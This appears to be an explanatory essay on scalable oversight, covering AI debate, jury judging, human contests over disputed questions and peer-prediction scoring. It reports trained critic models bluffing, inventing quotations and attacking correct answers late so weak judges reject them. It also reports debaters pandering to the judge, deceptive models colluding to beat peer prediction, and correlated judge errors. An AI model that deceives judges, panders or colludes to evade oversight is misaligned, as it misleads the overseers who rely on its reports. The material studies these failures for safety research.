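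The researchers are not very worried about Bob's lies, because users would see only Alice's first answer. Like a defence lawyer, Bob is there to attack the case as hard as possible, whatever the truth. This is reasonable as long as the judge can resist a bad critique. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, Bob started inventing quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training, where critics learn to bluff, than they did for Elasky and colleagues' untrained debaters.

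Another of their experiments suggests that honesty helps a player win only up to a point. When they used the answer key to reward Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking Alice or supporting her, he improved only slowly. Yet when they rewarded him for classifying her answers himself, he learned to do it reasonably well. Bob could recognise the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too erratic for him to learn from or too hard to change.

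Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and got a more worrying result. The proposer's solutions improved, but the judge's verdicts got worse, because the critic learned to condemn correct solutions so harshly that the judge rejected them. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could already solve most of the problems before training. A critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real flaws to report, which may have made bluffing a better strategy.

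Both teams used mathematics because a program can check the final answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when no such check exists. For those tasks, they suggest measuring success by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of a more powerful AI judge. This would show whether a weak judge can be brought to agree with a strong one, but any error the two share would count as a success.

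### Errors that judges share

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several. If seven judges each have a 70% chance of being right and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 87% of the time. But if a common misconception about a question leaves each judge with only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 29% of the time, which is worse than any single judge.

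Belief bias is one source of such errors. People tend to accept a weak argument if they already believe its conclusion, and to find fault with a strong one if they don't. A debater who knows the judge's beliefs can exploit this by choosing which claim the argument ends on. In protocols that narrow a dispute to a single final claim, a judge who is right about 99% of claims could still pick the wrong winner in debate after debate if a debater knows how to steer the dispute to the other 1%. Nearly all of these experiments measure average accuracy, which is a poor guide to that risk.

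Irving proposed work on these problems in a 2025 research agenda for the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Carro and colleagues, the agenda suggests that debates may benefit from several judges. They also describe a 2026 paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that juries could reduce this risk if their members are different enough. Adding members doesn't help if they all have the same bias.

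Carro and colleagues tested this with people and with AI models. When they combined the human judges' votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any method they tried. Individual accuracy did not improve when judges discussed the debate with each other, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

AI juries gained much less. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. When the judges were copies of one model, they tended to conform to the majority. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, lone judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed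 panels also had varied personas, such as different ages and backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from mixing models.

Other research suggests that different AI models are less independent than they look. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between judges' errors of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of one small model, where 1 would mean that they always err together. For stronger models the figure was about 0.7. Juries that mixed families of models still did worse than independent judges would have. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model was right 89.55% of the time at a third of the cost. In both papers the models assessed answers rather than debates, but their errors would presumably also be correlated when judging debates.

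A mixed jury is a way to cancel out individual errors, so it requires a question with a right answer. Tenants and landlords on a jury about rent control may disagree without either being mistaken. The majority verdict then depends on how many of each the organisers invited.

### Winning without an answer key

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used the test questions that most resemble contested ones. Its 145 questions were mostly moral dilemmas, along with matters of opinion such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. These questions can't have an answer key, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy. Instead, they tested whether a debater won more often when it argued for the answer it had given beforehand. To establish those answers, they asked each of four models every question several times in different words, and kept only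 the questions on which all four gave stable answers.

Debaters won less often when they argued against their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means arguing against one's own belief. Another possible explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' moral views, since it learned from much the same kinds of text. A debater arguing sincerely would then often have been defending a view the judge already held. Another finding fits this explanation fairly well. When a different model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance, even though they had lost more often.

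The debaters also tended to side with the judge. The researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' own, such as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice, and then let the models choose a side. They tended to choose the side the judge would presumably favour over the one they held themselves. The 2018 design lets debaters choose their answers in the hope that a good judge will reward true ones. If there is no truth for the judge to recognise, the same incentive to win encourages debaters to argue for whatever the judge already believes.

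Experiments on persuasion show how much a verdict can depend on the speaker. In the contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's advantage held for all ten policies. Each policy's merits were the same whoever was speaking, so the difference must come from the persuaders. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

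These contests had no opponent, so they were more like consultancy than debate. An equally skilled opponent should cancel much of the advantage, though perhaps not all of it. Both the AI persuaders and Bob benefited from writing at length, so if one side of a dispute has more quotable facts, its debater will keep an advantage even when both debaters write equally long arguments.

Researchers can match debaters for skill. In *This House Debates AI*, the language model Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and independent raters gave it 51.2% of the wins. Researchers can also have each debater argue both sides, as Carro and colleagues did in some of their 2025 debates. If the same side keeps winning no matter who defends it, the debaters' skill isn't the reason. That side may have the better case, or the judge may have favored it from the start,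 and without an answer key researchers can't tell which from the win rate.

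## What happened when people settled contested questions by contest?

People have held contests over disputed questions for decades, even when there was no known answer to check against. They agreed on rules, put up money or reputations, and named someone or something to decide the result. How the losers reacted matters as much as who won, because a verdict settles little if only the winner accepts it.

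### A $100,000 debate about COVID-19

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to answer disputed questions with explicit probabilities. Its analysts start with the odds of a claim and multiply them by a factor for each piece of evidence. They concluded that COVID-19 probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions and to let a debate decide the bet if nothing else could. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, accepted. He argued that the virus passed from animals to people (zoonosis) at Wuhan's Huanan Seafood Market, where the animals were on sale.

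Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes the contest. Each side put up $100,000. They agreed on two judges with scientific training, one in bacteriology and immunology and the other in applied mathematics, and paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The two sides met in three video sessions, on early cases, viral genetics and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides presented their arguments and then answered questions for three hours. The judges gave separate verdicts and could declare a draw.

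Miller's savings were at stake, so he estimated his chances beforehand. He thought there was an 80% chance that a fair judge would favour zoonosis. If the judges erred independently, the chance of both favouring a laboratory origin was 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they shared a misconception, it could have been closer to 20%.

In early 2024, both judges chose zoonosis. Wilf paid but didn't change his mind. Rootclaim still puts the probability of a laboratory leak at 94% and says its own mistakes in structuring the debate led the judges to the less likely answer.

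By the end, much of the dispute was about how likely a laboratory leak was to produce a first confirmed case at the market. The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor there, and about half of the first 40 had some connection with the market. Miller argued that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan. Since about one resident in 10,000 worked at the market, he put the chance of a leak producing such a first case at only 1 in 10,000. Wilf replied that the virus spreads well in crowded markets with cold, wet surfaces, and that several later outbreaks in China began in seafood markets without any infected wildlife. Miller attributed those outbreaks to imported frozen food.

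Wilf thinks the market is the only strong evidence for zoonosis. He argues in his reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that without it, even Alexander's estimate would become a 94% probability of a leak. So the debaters found a small claim that the larger one largely depended on, as debate is supposed to make them do. But the judges couldn't check it, because nobody can repeat a lab leak many times and count how often the first known patient works at the market.

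Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, also complains that when the judges couldn't decide between the sides, they ended up with something like an average, which favoured whoever had given the more extreme numbers. He had deliberately kept his own factors moderate to allow for mistakes in his reasoning. He said he could have argued that a striking feature of the virus's genome had a one in a million chance of evolving naturally, but he claimed only 1 in 20. A judge torn between giving the market evidence a factor of 10,000 and giving it no weight might settle on 100, which would outweigh Wilf's 20.

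This is a weakness in any debate where players state their own confidence, but it may not have decided this one. Both judges said their calculations only supplemented their ordinary reasoning. One wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before attempting a calculation, and doubted that the method was appropriate.

Six people who had followed the debate closely, including the debaters and judges, each worked out the odds:

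| Person | Role | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Miller | Debater for zoonosis | 500 billion billion to 1 against a leak |
| Eric Stansifer | Judge | 1,300 to 1 against |
| Will van Treuren | Judge | 300 to 1 against |
| Daniel Filan | Observer | 25 to 1 against |
| Scott Alexander | Observer | 16 to 1 against |
| Saar Wilf | Debater for a leak | 500 to 1 in favour |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by 23 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most of that comes from Miller's figure, which he got by multiplying some twenty steps together to mock the 700 million to 1 that Wilf had mentioned. Without it, the range is still nearly six orders of magnitude. The judges and observers all favoured zoonosis, but their odds differed by a factor of about 80. On a more evenly balanced question, that would turn an 80% probability into 5%.

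Alexander, who had been paid $1,000 to hold the stakes, went from about 50% to 90% confidence in zoonosis and said he learned more from the debate than he would have from 15 hours of research alone. Unlike the judges' verdict, the betting separated who would win the debate from whether the virus had leaked. On a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, the laboratory side started as the 70% favourite to win the debate and fell steadily as the videos appeared. A separate market on whether the virus had leaked fell only from about 70% to 60%. Alexander suggested that bettors may have thought Miller was an excellent debater who was wrong, or that most of them never watched the debate.

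Miller was better prepared. He had slides ready for almost every objection, and Wilf said Miller probably knew more about the virus's origins than anyone else in the world. Wilf has since moved most of the contest into writing. Under Rootclaim's current rules, the debaters take turns adding to a shared document over 30 days, and the judges comment throughout. The word limit falls each round, from 10,000 to 7,000 to 4,900, so that nobody can win by flooding the document. The judges don't look up sources, because exposing a misleading citation is the opponent's job. If the judges disagree, the debaters split the pot.

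A group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, studied the question at about the same time and put the probability of zoonosis at 75%, which gives the verdict some support. But they listed the debate among their ten most interesting sources, so their view wasn't fully independent of it.

The public argument has continued regardless. Weissman (2026) argues that infections were already fairly widespread before the first known cases at the market, while the virologist Angela Rasmussen defends a natural origin in the combative *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*. According to *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026), Ashish Jha, who had coordinated President Biden's pandemic response, said in August 2026 that he now considered a leak more likely.

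### A court for scientific facts

The debaters agreed that they were arguing about a fact, but many public disputes mix facts with values. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted the facts in such disputes judged separately. In 1967 he proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" because he thought people often misrepresented facts for political ends. A presidential task force he chaired took up the idea in *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1976).

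Each side would appoint a case manager, who would submit statements of scientific fact. The judges would reject any statement that expressed a value judgment. Each case manager would say which of the opponent's statements they accepted, and the court would publish those as agreed. The two sides would argue in public over the rest. Finally, the judges would publish their opinions on the disputed statements, say where nobody knew enough, and suggest research that might help.

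Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, says that the science court would neither make nor recommend policy decisions, and would only give people without scientific training the facts they needed to decide. The stakes would therefore be indirect. For example, an official finding that a chemical was harmless would greatly help its manufacturer in the political argument that followed.

The science court procedure resembles AI debate in sending only the disputed claims to the judges, and it has a sensible way to stop when the evidence runs out. But the whole procedure depended on separating facts from values, and critics doubted that anyone could do this. According to *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks, 1980), the court was meant for controversies in which experts disagreed about both the facts and their proper interpretation, and values enter most easily through interpretation.

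*Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (Mazur, 1981) gives the example of someone claiming that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year harms people. The claim is hard to disprove, even though it looks like a plain question of fact, because proving that something has no effect is intrinsically difficult. The juice's defenders can show only that studies haven't found any harm, and the studies may have been too small to detect it.

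The judges must therefore decide how much evidence is enough. The stronger the evidence they require before finding the juice harmful, the less often they will condemn a harmless drink and the more often they will miss a harmful one. Which mistake is worse depends on how one weighs health against the freedom to sell and drink juice. The court could try to avoid the choice by publishing a probability instead of a verdict, but the judges would still have to choose which harms to examine and over what period.

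The federal government never held the trial the task force had proposed. Minnesota came closer in 1977, when its governor, Rudy Perpich, offered a science court to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. The farmers worried about their health, but they also objected to losing land and doubted that anyone needed the electricity. A ruling on health effects would have left those complaints unanswered while making the farmers look as if they had lost. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never sat. People have good reason to refuse a contest if they expect to lose the larger argument once its terms are fixed.

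### Rival theories of consciousness

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree about a theory design an experiment together and record in advance what each theory predicts. Neither side can then reinterpret its theory to fit the results. Committing in advance had a similar effect in the game with handwritten digits, where the liar did worse when it had to name a digit at the start.

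The Cogitate Consortium used this method to test two theories of consciousness in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part. Proponents of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how far a system's parts form a unified whole, and they expect to find its physical basis mainly towards the back of the cortex.

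Researchers who belonged to neither camp recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The table gives some of the main predictions.

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees | Partly: it carried the kind of image, but not some other features, such as which way a face pointed |
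| Global workspace | It responds again when the image disappears | Mostly absent |
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the image | Found |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised for that time | Not found |

Neither theory came out intact. Unlike in a zero-sum debate, both sides could lose, and arguably both did.

Neither camp gave up its theory, perhaps with good reason. Researchers can't predict brain recordings from an abstract theory without extra assumptions about where to look and what the instruments can detect, so a failed prediction may mean only that one of those assumptions was wrong. For example, a defender of integrated information theory can ask whether the electrodes covered enough of the brain to pick up the missing synchrony.

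Critics used the same gap to deny the theories credit for their successes. After the consortium presented early results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They praised how the experiments were done, but said the predictions came from particular theorists and had no real logical connection to the theory's core ideas. Central to the theory is a mathematical measure of integration, which nobody can calculate for a whole brain.

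INTREPID, another collaboration on consciousness, faced a related problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that when theories set out to explain different things, a test on which they all make a prediction may concern something peripheral to each of them. The organisers can choose tests that are central to one theory and accept tentative predictions from the others, or choose tests on which all the theories can compete but whose results matter little to any of them.

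Participants still often find such projects useful. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned under which conditions each side's theory held, a result that a judge who only picks a winner would miss.

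The same event in 2023 settled a much simpler contest. In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch had bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded and handed over the wine. This was relatively easy because the bet didn't depend on which theory was right, and Koch could see that his colleagues still disagreed.

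### Forecasters who disagree about AI

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question that no experiment can answer yet. The definition covered human extinction and certain kinds of collapse lasting at least a million years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

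The participants were 11 "concerned" people, who were AI safety researchers or knew the field well, and 11 "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls where they had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. No judge chose a winner, and no prize depended on the result. The aim was to find "cruxes", questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100.

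The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Argument explains little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The remaining disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

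Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics didn't find theoretical arguments very persuasive but said a demonstration like this would worry them. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one.

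Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Their example shows why a good question can have such a small expected effect. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast drops to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. Because the large drop is unlikely, the likelier rise has to be small for the weighted average to stay at 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if a single question could be expected to close most of a large gap, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

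The groups were much closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. The skeptics put the chance of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this to happen in 2450.

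The two groups' different starting points lay behind this. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. Each is a reasonable generalisation from history, and no event before 2030 will show which applies to AI. Participants in both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, so they were partly relying on people they trusted instead of judging every argument themselves.

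Most of the project's questions are due to resolve in 2030, but one earlier forecast can already be checked. In the institute's 2022 tournament, from which the skeptics were recruited, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The experts were closer, though accuracy about a mathematics contest may be little evidence of accuracy about extinction. The institute leaves open how much accuracy on the 2030 questions should increase trust in someone's view of 2100.

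The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a standing panel that makes regular forecasts about AI, and there has been a dispute over how its answers were reported. *Introducing LEAP* gave the chance of slow progress as 28%. A reader pointed out that the panel had been asked which of several scenarios would best match reality. If none of them fits well, slow progress could be the best match without happening. The institute agreed to correct the wording.

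### Bets on a suit and an invasion

The same kind of ambiguity can cost people a lot of money. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, whoever creates a contract writes the criteria for deciding whether the event has happened. If traders dispute the outcome, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. The system rewards those who vote with the majority and penalises the rest.

One market in 2025 asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes since Russia's invasion in 2022. The criteria required a photograph or video of him "wearing a suit", with a consensus of credible reporting as the source. At a NATO summit in June he wore a black jacket with matching trousers. Several news organisations called it a suit, but others were less sure because the jacket resembled his usual field dress. Traders had exchanged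 more than $200 million in contracts by the time the token holders voted that he had not worn a suit. Many who had bet on "yes" accused the voters of manipulation.

Everyone agreed on what Zelensky was wearing. There were clear photographs, and the judges needed no special knowledge to understand them. The dispute was entirely about whether the outfit counted as a "suit", and the writer of the criteria hadn't foreseen such a borderline case. Appealing to credible reporting didn't help, because journalists were using the word loosely and had no reason to think that millions of dollars depended on it.

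A market on whether the United States would invade Venezuela was worded more carefully, requiring a military offensive "intended to establish control" over some part of the country. In January 2026, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in a raid and flew him to the United States, and President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela. Polymarket said a raid to capture one man didn't qualify. Traders who had bet on an invasion objected that soldiers had entered by force and that Trump had announced an intention to take control. More than $10 million was at stake. The more careful wording prevented some arguments about what counts as an invasion, but it led to a new one about what the government intended.

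In these markets, one side wins exactly what the other loses and the result is binding, so money changes hands. But the voting rule gives each token holder a reason to predict how the others will vote instead of reading the criteria. This is efficient when the answer is obvious, because everyone expects everyone else to give it. When the answer isn't obvious, a voter who thinks the outfit was a suit but expects most others to vote "no" does better to vote "no" as well. Token holders may also have bets on the outcome they are voting on.

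### How far the comparison with AI goes

Each of these contests happened at most once, so they can't show how often a good procedure finds the truth. Even if someone proved that the virus came from the market, the Rootclaim verdict would be weak evidence that debate works, because one correct choice between two answers could easily be luck. People disagreeing with the verdict afterwards is only weak evidence that debate fails, since they may reject a sound verdict out of pride or because their careers depend on the losing theory.

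AI debates avoid some of the problems that spoiled the human ones. Researchers can reset an AI system, have it argue the other side with equal conviction, and repeat the contest fifty times in front of new judges. Nobody could ask Miller to forget what he knew and argue for a laboratory leak. Training also changes a model that loses, whereas losing left Wilf more confident than before. But the people who have to live with the answer still need to accept it, and a model's compliance doesn't persuade them.

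In other ways, the human contests were easier to judge. The judges in the COVID-19 debate had relevant training and about 100 hours each to study the arguments, and their single verdict cost $10,000. Nobody could give that much attention to every verdict in AI training. Alexander also thought that the debate worked partly because intelligent, informed people were still undecided about the origin of COVID-19. In a debate about whether the Earth is flat, one side would reject any competent judge as biased, and the few people who had no opinion would make poor judges.

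The human participants also seem to have believed what they argued. Wilf and Miller risked their own money on their conclusions, and the theorists in the consciousness experiment had spent years on their ideas. A model trained to win may not believe its case. So these contests provide little evidence of how well judges would resist a skilled debater who knows its answer is false, which is the case AI debate is meant to handle.

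## Can a contest be scored when nobody can check the answer?

Review websites have a version of this problem because they want honest ratings of restaurants but can't look up how good a restaurant really is. If a site paid reviewers for agreeing with each other, someone who had a bad meal at a popular restaurant would earn more by praising it. Economists have proposed subtler payments that still depend only on what other people say, and AI researchers have begun to borrow them.

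### Paying people to predict each other

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a method called peer prediction, which pays each reviewer according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's.

Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. Diners enjoy 85% of meals at a good restaurant and 45% at a bad one. After one enjoyable meal, the chance that the next diner will enjoy theirs is 71%. After one bad meal, it is 54%. A diner who has just had a bad meal should still expect the next report to be favourable, so paying her for matching that report would tempt her to lie.

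Under peer prediction, the site turns her report into one of these two probabilities. It then pays her the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the next diner's report. The table shows her choices after a bad meal.

| Her report | Chance the site gives to a good report next | Score if the next report is good | Score if it is bad | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
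| "Good" | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

The reviewer loses less by being honest. The site can add a constant to every score so that nobody ends up paying, or multiply all the scores until the gain from honesty outweighs the effort of reviewing carefully or a bribe from the owner.

Honesty is best only if the next diner is honest too. If everyone always says "good", each gets −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. Nobody gains by being the first to tell the truth, so always saying "good" is also an equilibrium, and the reviews then carry no information. Miller and colleagues suggest funding each reviewer's payment from another reviewer's, so that they can't all gain by colluding. That removes the profit from always saying "good", but a lone honest reviewer would still lose by telling the truth.

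The site must also know the probabilities, and reviewers must agree with them. A reviewer who knows something extra about the next reviewer's opinion may adjust her report to match it. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist who reviews a proposal alongside computer scientists and can guess what they will think of it. They suggest asking her to rate the proposal separately from each discipline's point of view.

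### Answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities. Respondents give their own answer and predict what share of people will choose each answer. An answer then earns an information score:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. An answer scores well if it is more common than predicted, even if most people chose something else.

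Suppose a survey asks whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. The 60% who wrongly say Sydney expect few people to disagree, and predict that 15% will say Canberra. The 40% who know it's Canberra also know that the mistake is common, and predict that 40% will say Canberra.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 60% | 74% | −0.21 |
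| Canberra | 40% | 22% | +0.59 |

Sydney would win a majority vote, but Canberra gets the higher information score. Respondents also receive a score for the accuracy of their predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

Telling the truth is the best strategy if others do too, because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the answer is Canberra will usually expect more people to say so than the average respondent expects, so she will see Canberra as the answer most likely to be more common than predicted. This reasoning holds only if there are many respondents who start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. According to MIT's *bayesian truth serum*, researchers have applied the method to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

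The method can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares. If 95% say Sydney and the predicted share is 90%, Sydney scores +0.05. Canberra, with 5% against a predicted 10%, scores −0.69. The correct answer wins only if enough people know it and the others underestimate how many do. If everyone agrees to say Sydney and predicts that everyone will, all the scores are zero and we learn nothing from the survey.

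### Testing peer prediction on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question in writing. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that supplied the help earns:

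score = ln(probability with help) − ln(probability without help)

If reading the second answer makes the first answer four times as likely, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the expert never has to say which answer is right.

In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers, with no answer key, to train it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It recovered less when a 7-billion-parameter judge graded the answers directly.

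Peer prediction also became better at exposing deception as the expert became weaker relative to the models it was scoring. Direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can mostly work out the answer alone, so other models' answers change its estimates very little. A weak expert relies on those answers, so an honest one improves its estimates a great deal and a deceptive one makes them considerably worse.

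This would be very useful for supervising models that people can't follow, but the results had three important limits. The first was the number of deceptive models. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when there were two or three of them. Scoring with a much smaller expert resisted deception better, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theory covers a single model that deviates from honesty, not a group that lies together, and AI debaters that share a reward have the same incentive to collude.

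Second, the results depended heavily on the subject. Across areas of mathematics, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80, and in biology it was 0.82. In the humanities it was 0.02, and in general knowledge it was −0.56, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models start from more similar beliefs in scientific subjects, as the theory requires.

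The choice of expert mattered too. For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible in mathematics, but it is impossible in a subject where no answers are known.

### Payment by a later forecast

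A prediction market normally pays out once it is known whether an event happened. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay out without this information. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and the organiser pays everyone else according to how far they moved the forecast towards the final one.

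Suppose the forecast stands at 50% and Ana raises it to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, she scores 0.8 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) = +0.17. If it is 40%, she scores −0.17.

The final forecast is used in place of the true answer because the final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and has evidence of their own. But Ana's forecast also influences the final one, and she earns most when the final forecaster agrees with her and is nearly certain, so she may be tempted to exaggerate. Srinivasan and colleagues address this by paying her only if enough people forecast after her, because their evidence then outweighs her influence. They prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under this rule.

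The proof assumes that all the forecasters reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and have at least slightly informative evidence. It also assumes that, once the true answer is known, one forecaster's evidence doesn't help predict another's. Ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions for their guarantee, but the true answer is revealed at the end, which can show that everyone was wrong.

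As with reviews, honesty is one of several equilibria. In another, everyone repeats the opening forecast, so nobody improves on it and all the scored payments are zero, which is less than honest forecasters would earn. In a third, everyone swaps "yes" and "no", reporting 20% when they mean 80%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider both less plausible than honesty, but they note that experiments with earlier mechanisms of this kind gave mixed results and call for tests of their own mechanism.

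*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, calling a market that pays out at its own final price a bubble with no fundamental value. In one project it describes, researchers ran markets on whether published findings would replicate, but the replications took so long that they paid traders at the final prices. The markets predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected the real results to determine their pay. Traders who know that the final price will determine their pay have more reason to study each other, like the token holders who voted on Zelensky's suit.

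### Predicting where a judge will settle

In 2020, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a version with a human judge in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what the judge will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, then shows the judge whatever will make their opinion differ most from that prediction. For example, the first model might predict that the judge will give rent control a 60% chance of reducing homelessness. The adversary shows the judge a study of housing lost under rent control, and the judge's estimate drops to 35%. Next time, the first model should predict a lower figure, unless it also predicts a good reply to the study.

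Ideally, training ends when the adversary can find no argument that moves the judge away from the first model's prediction. At that point, the first model has accounted for every argument the adversary could use. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models and lists one advantage as each player trying to do well only on the current step, with less reason to plan far ahead.

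The prediction will be true if good arguments can change any false opinion the judge holds and no argument can permanently change a true one. Otherwise, the judge may settle on something false. For example, someone who distrusts all statistics may hold a false opinion that no evidence can change. A judge may also never settle, if something could change every opinion they reach.

Even a reasonable judge can reach the wrong answer when time is short. Suppose 60 of 100 coins show heads, and the adversary can reveal only ten. The judge counts the heads among those ten and assumes that half of the other 90 are heads. If the model predicts 55, the adversary reveals ten tails and the judge estimates 45. If it predicts 45, the adversary reveals ten heads and the judge estimates 55. The model's safest prediction is 50, although both models have the correct answer, 60.

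Hubinger suggested that the adversary could also quote the first model's answers to smaller questions, so that a judge who can add only two numbers could still check a long sum. One reader objected that false answers can support each other. The judge might accept that 8 − 5 = 2 based on the model's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and accept that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. A debate avoids this if it is long enough for the opponent to point out the circular reasoning, but in market making the judge's opinion can be stable because each error supports the other.

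### Surviving the critics

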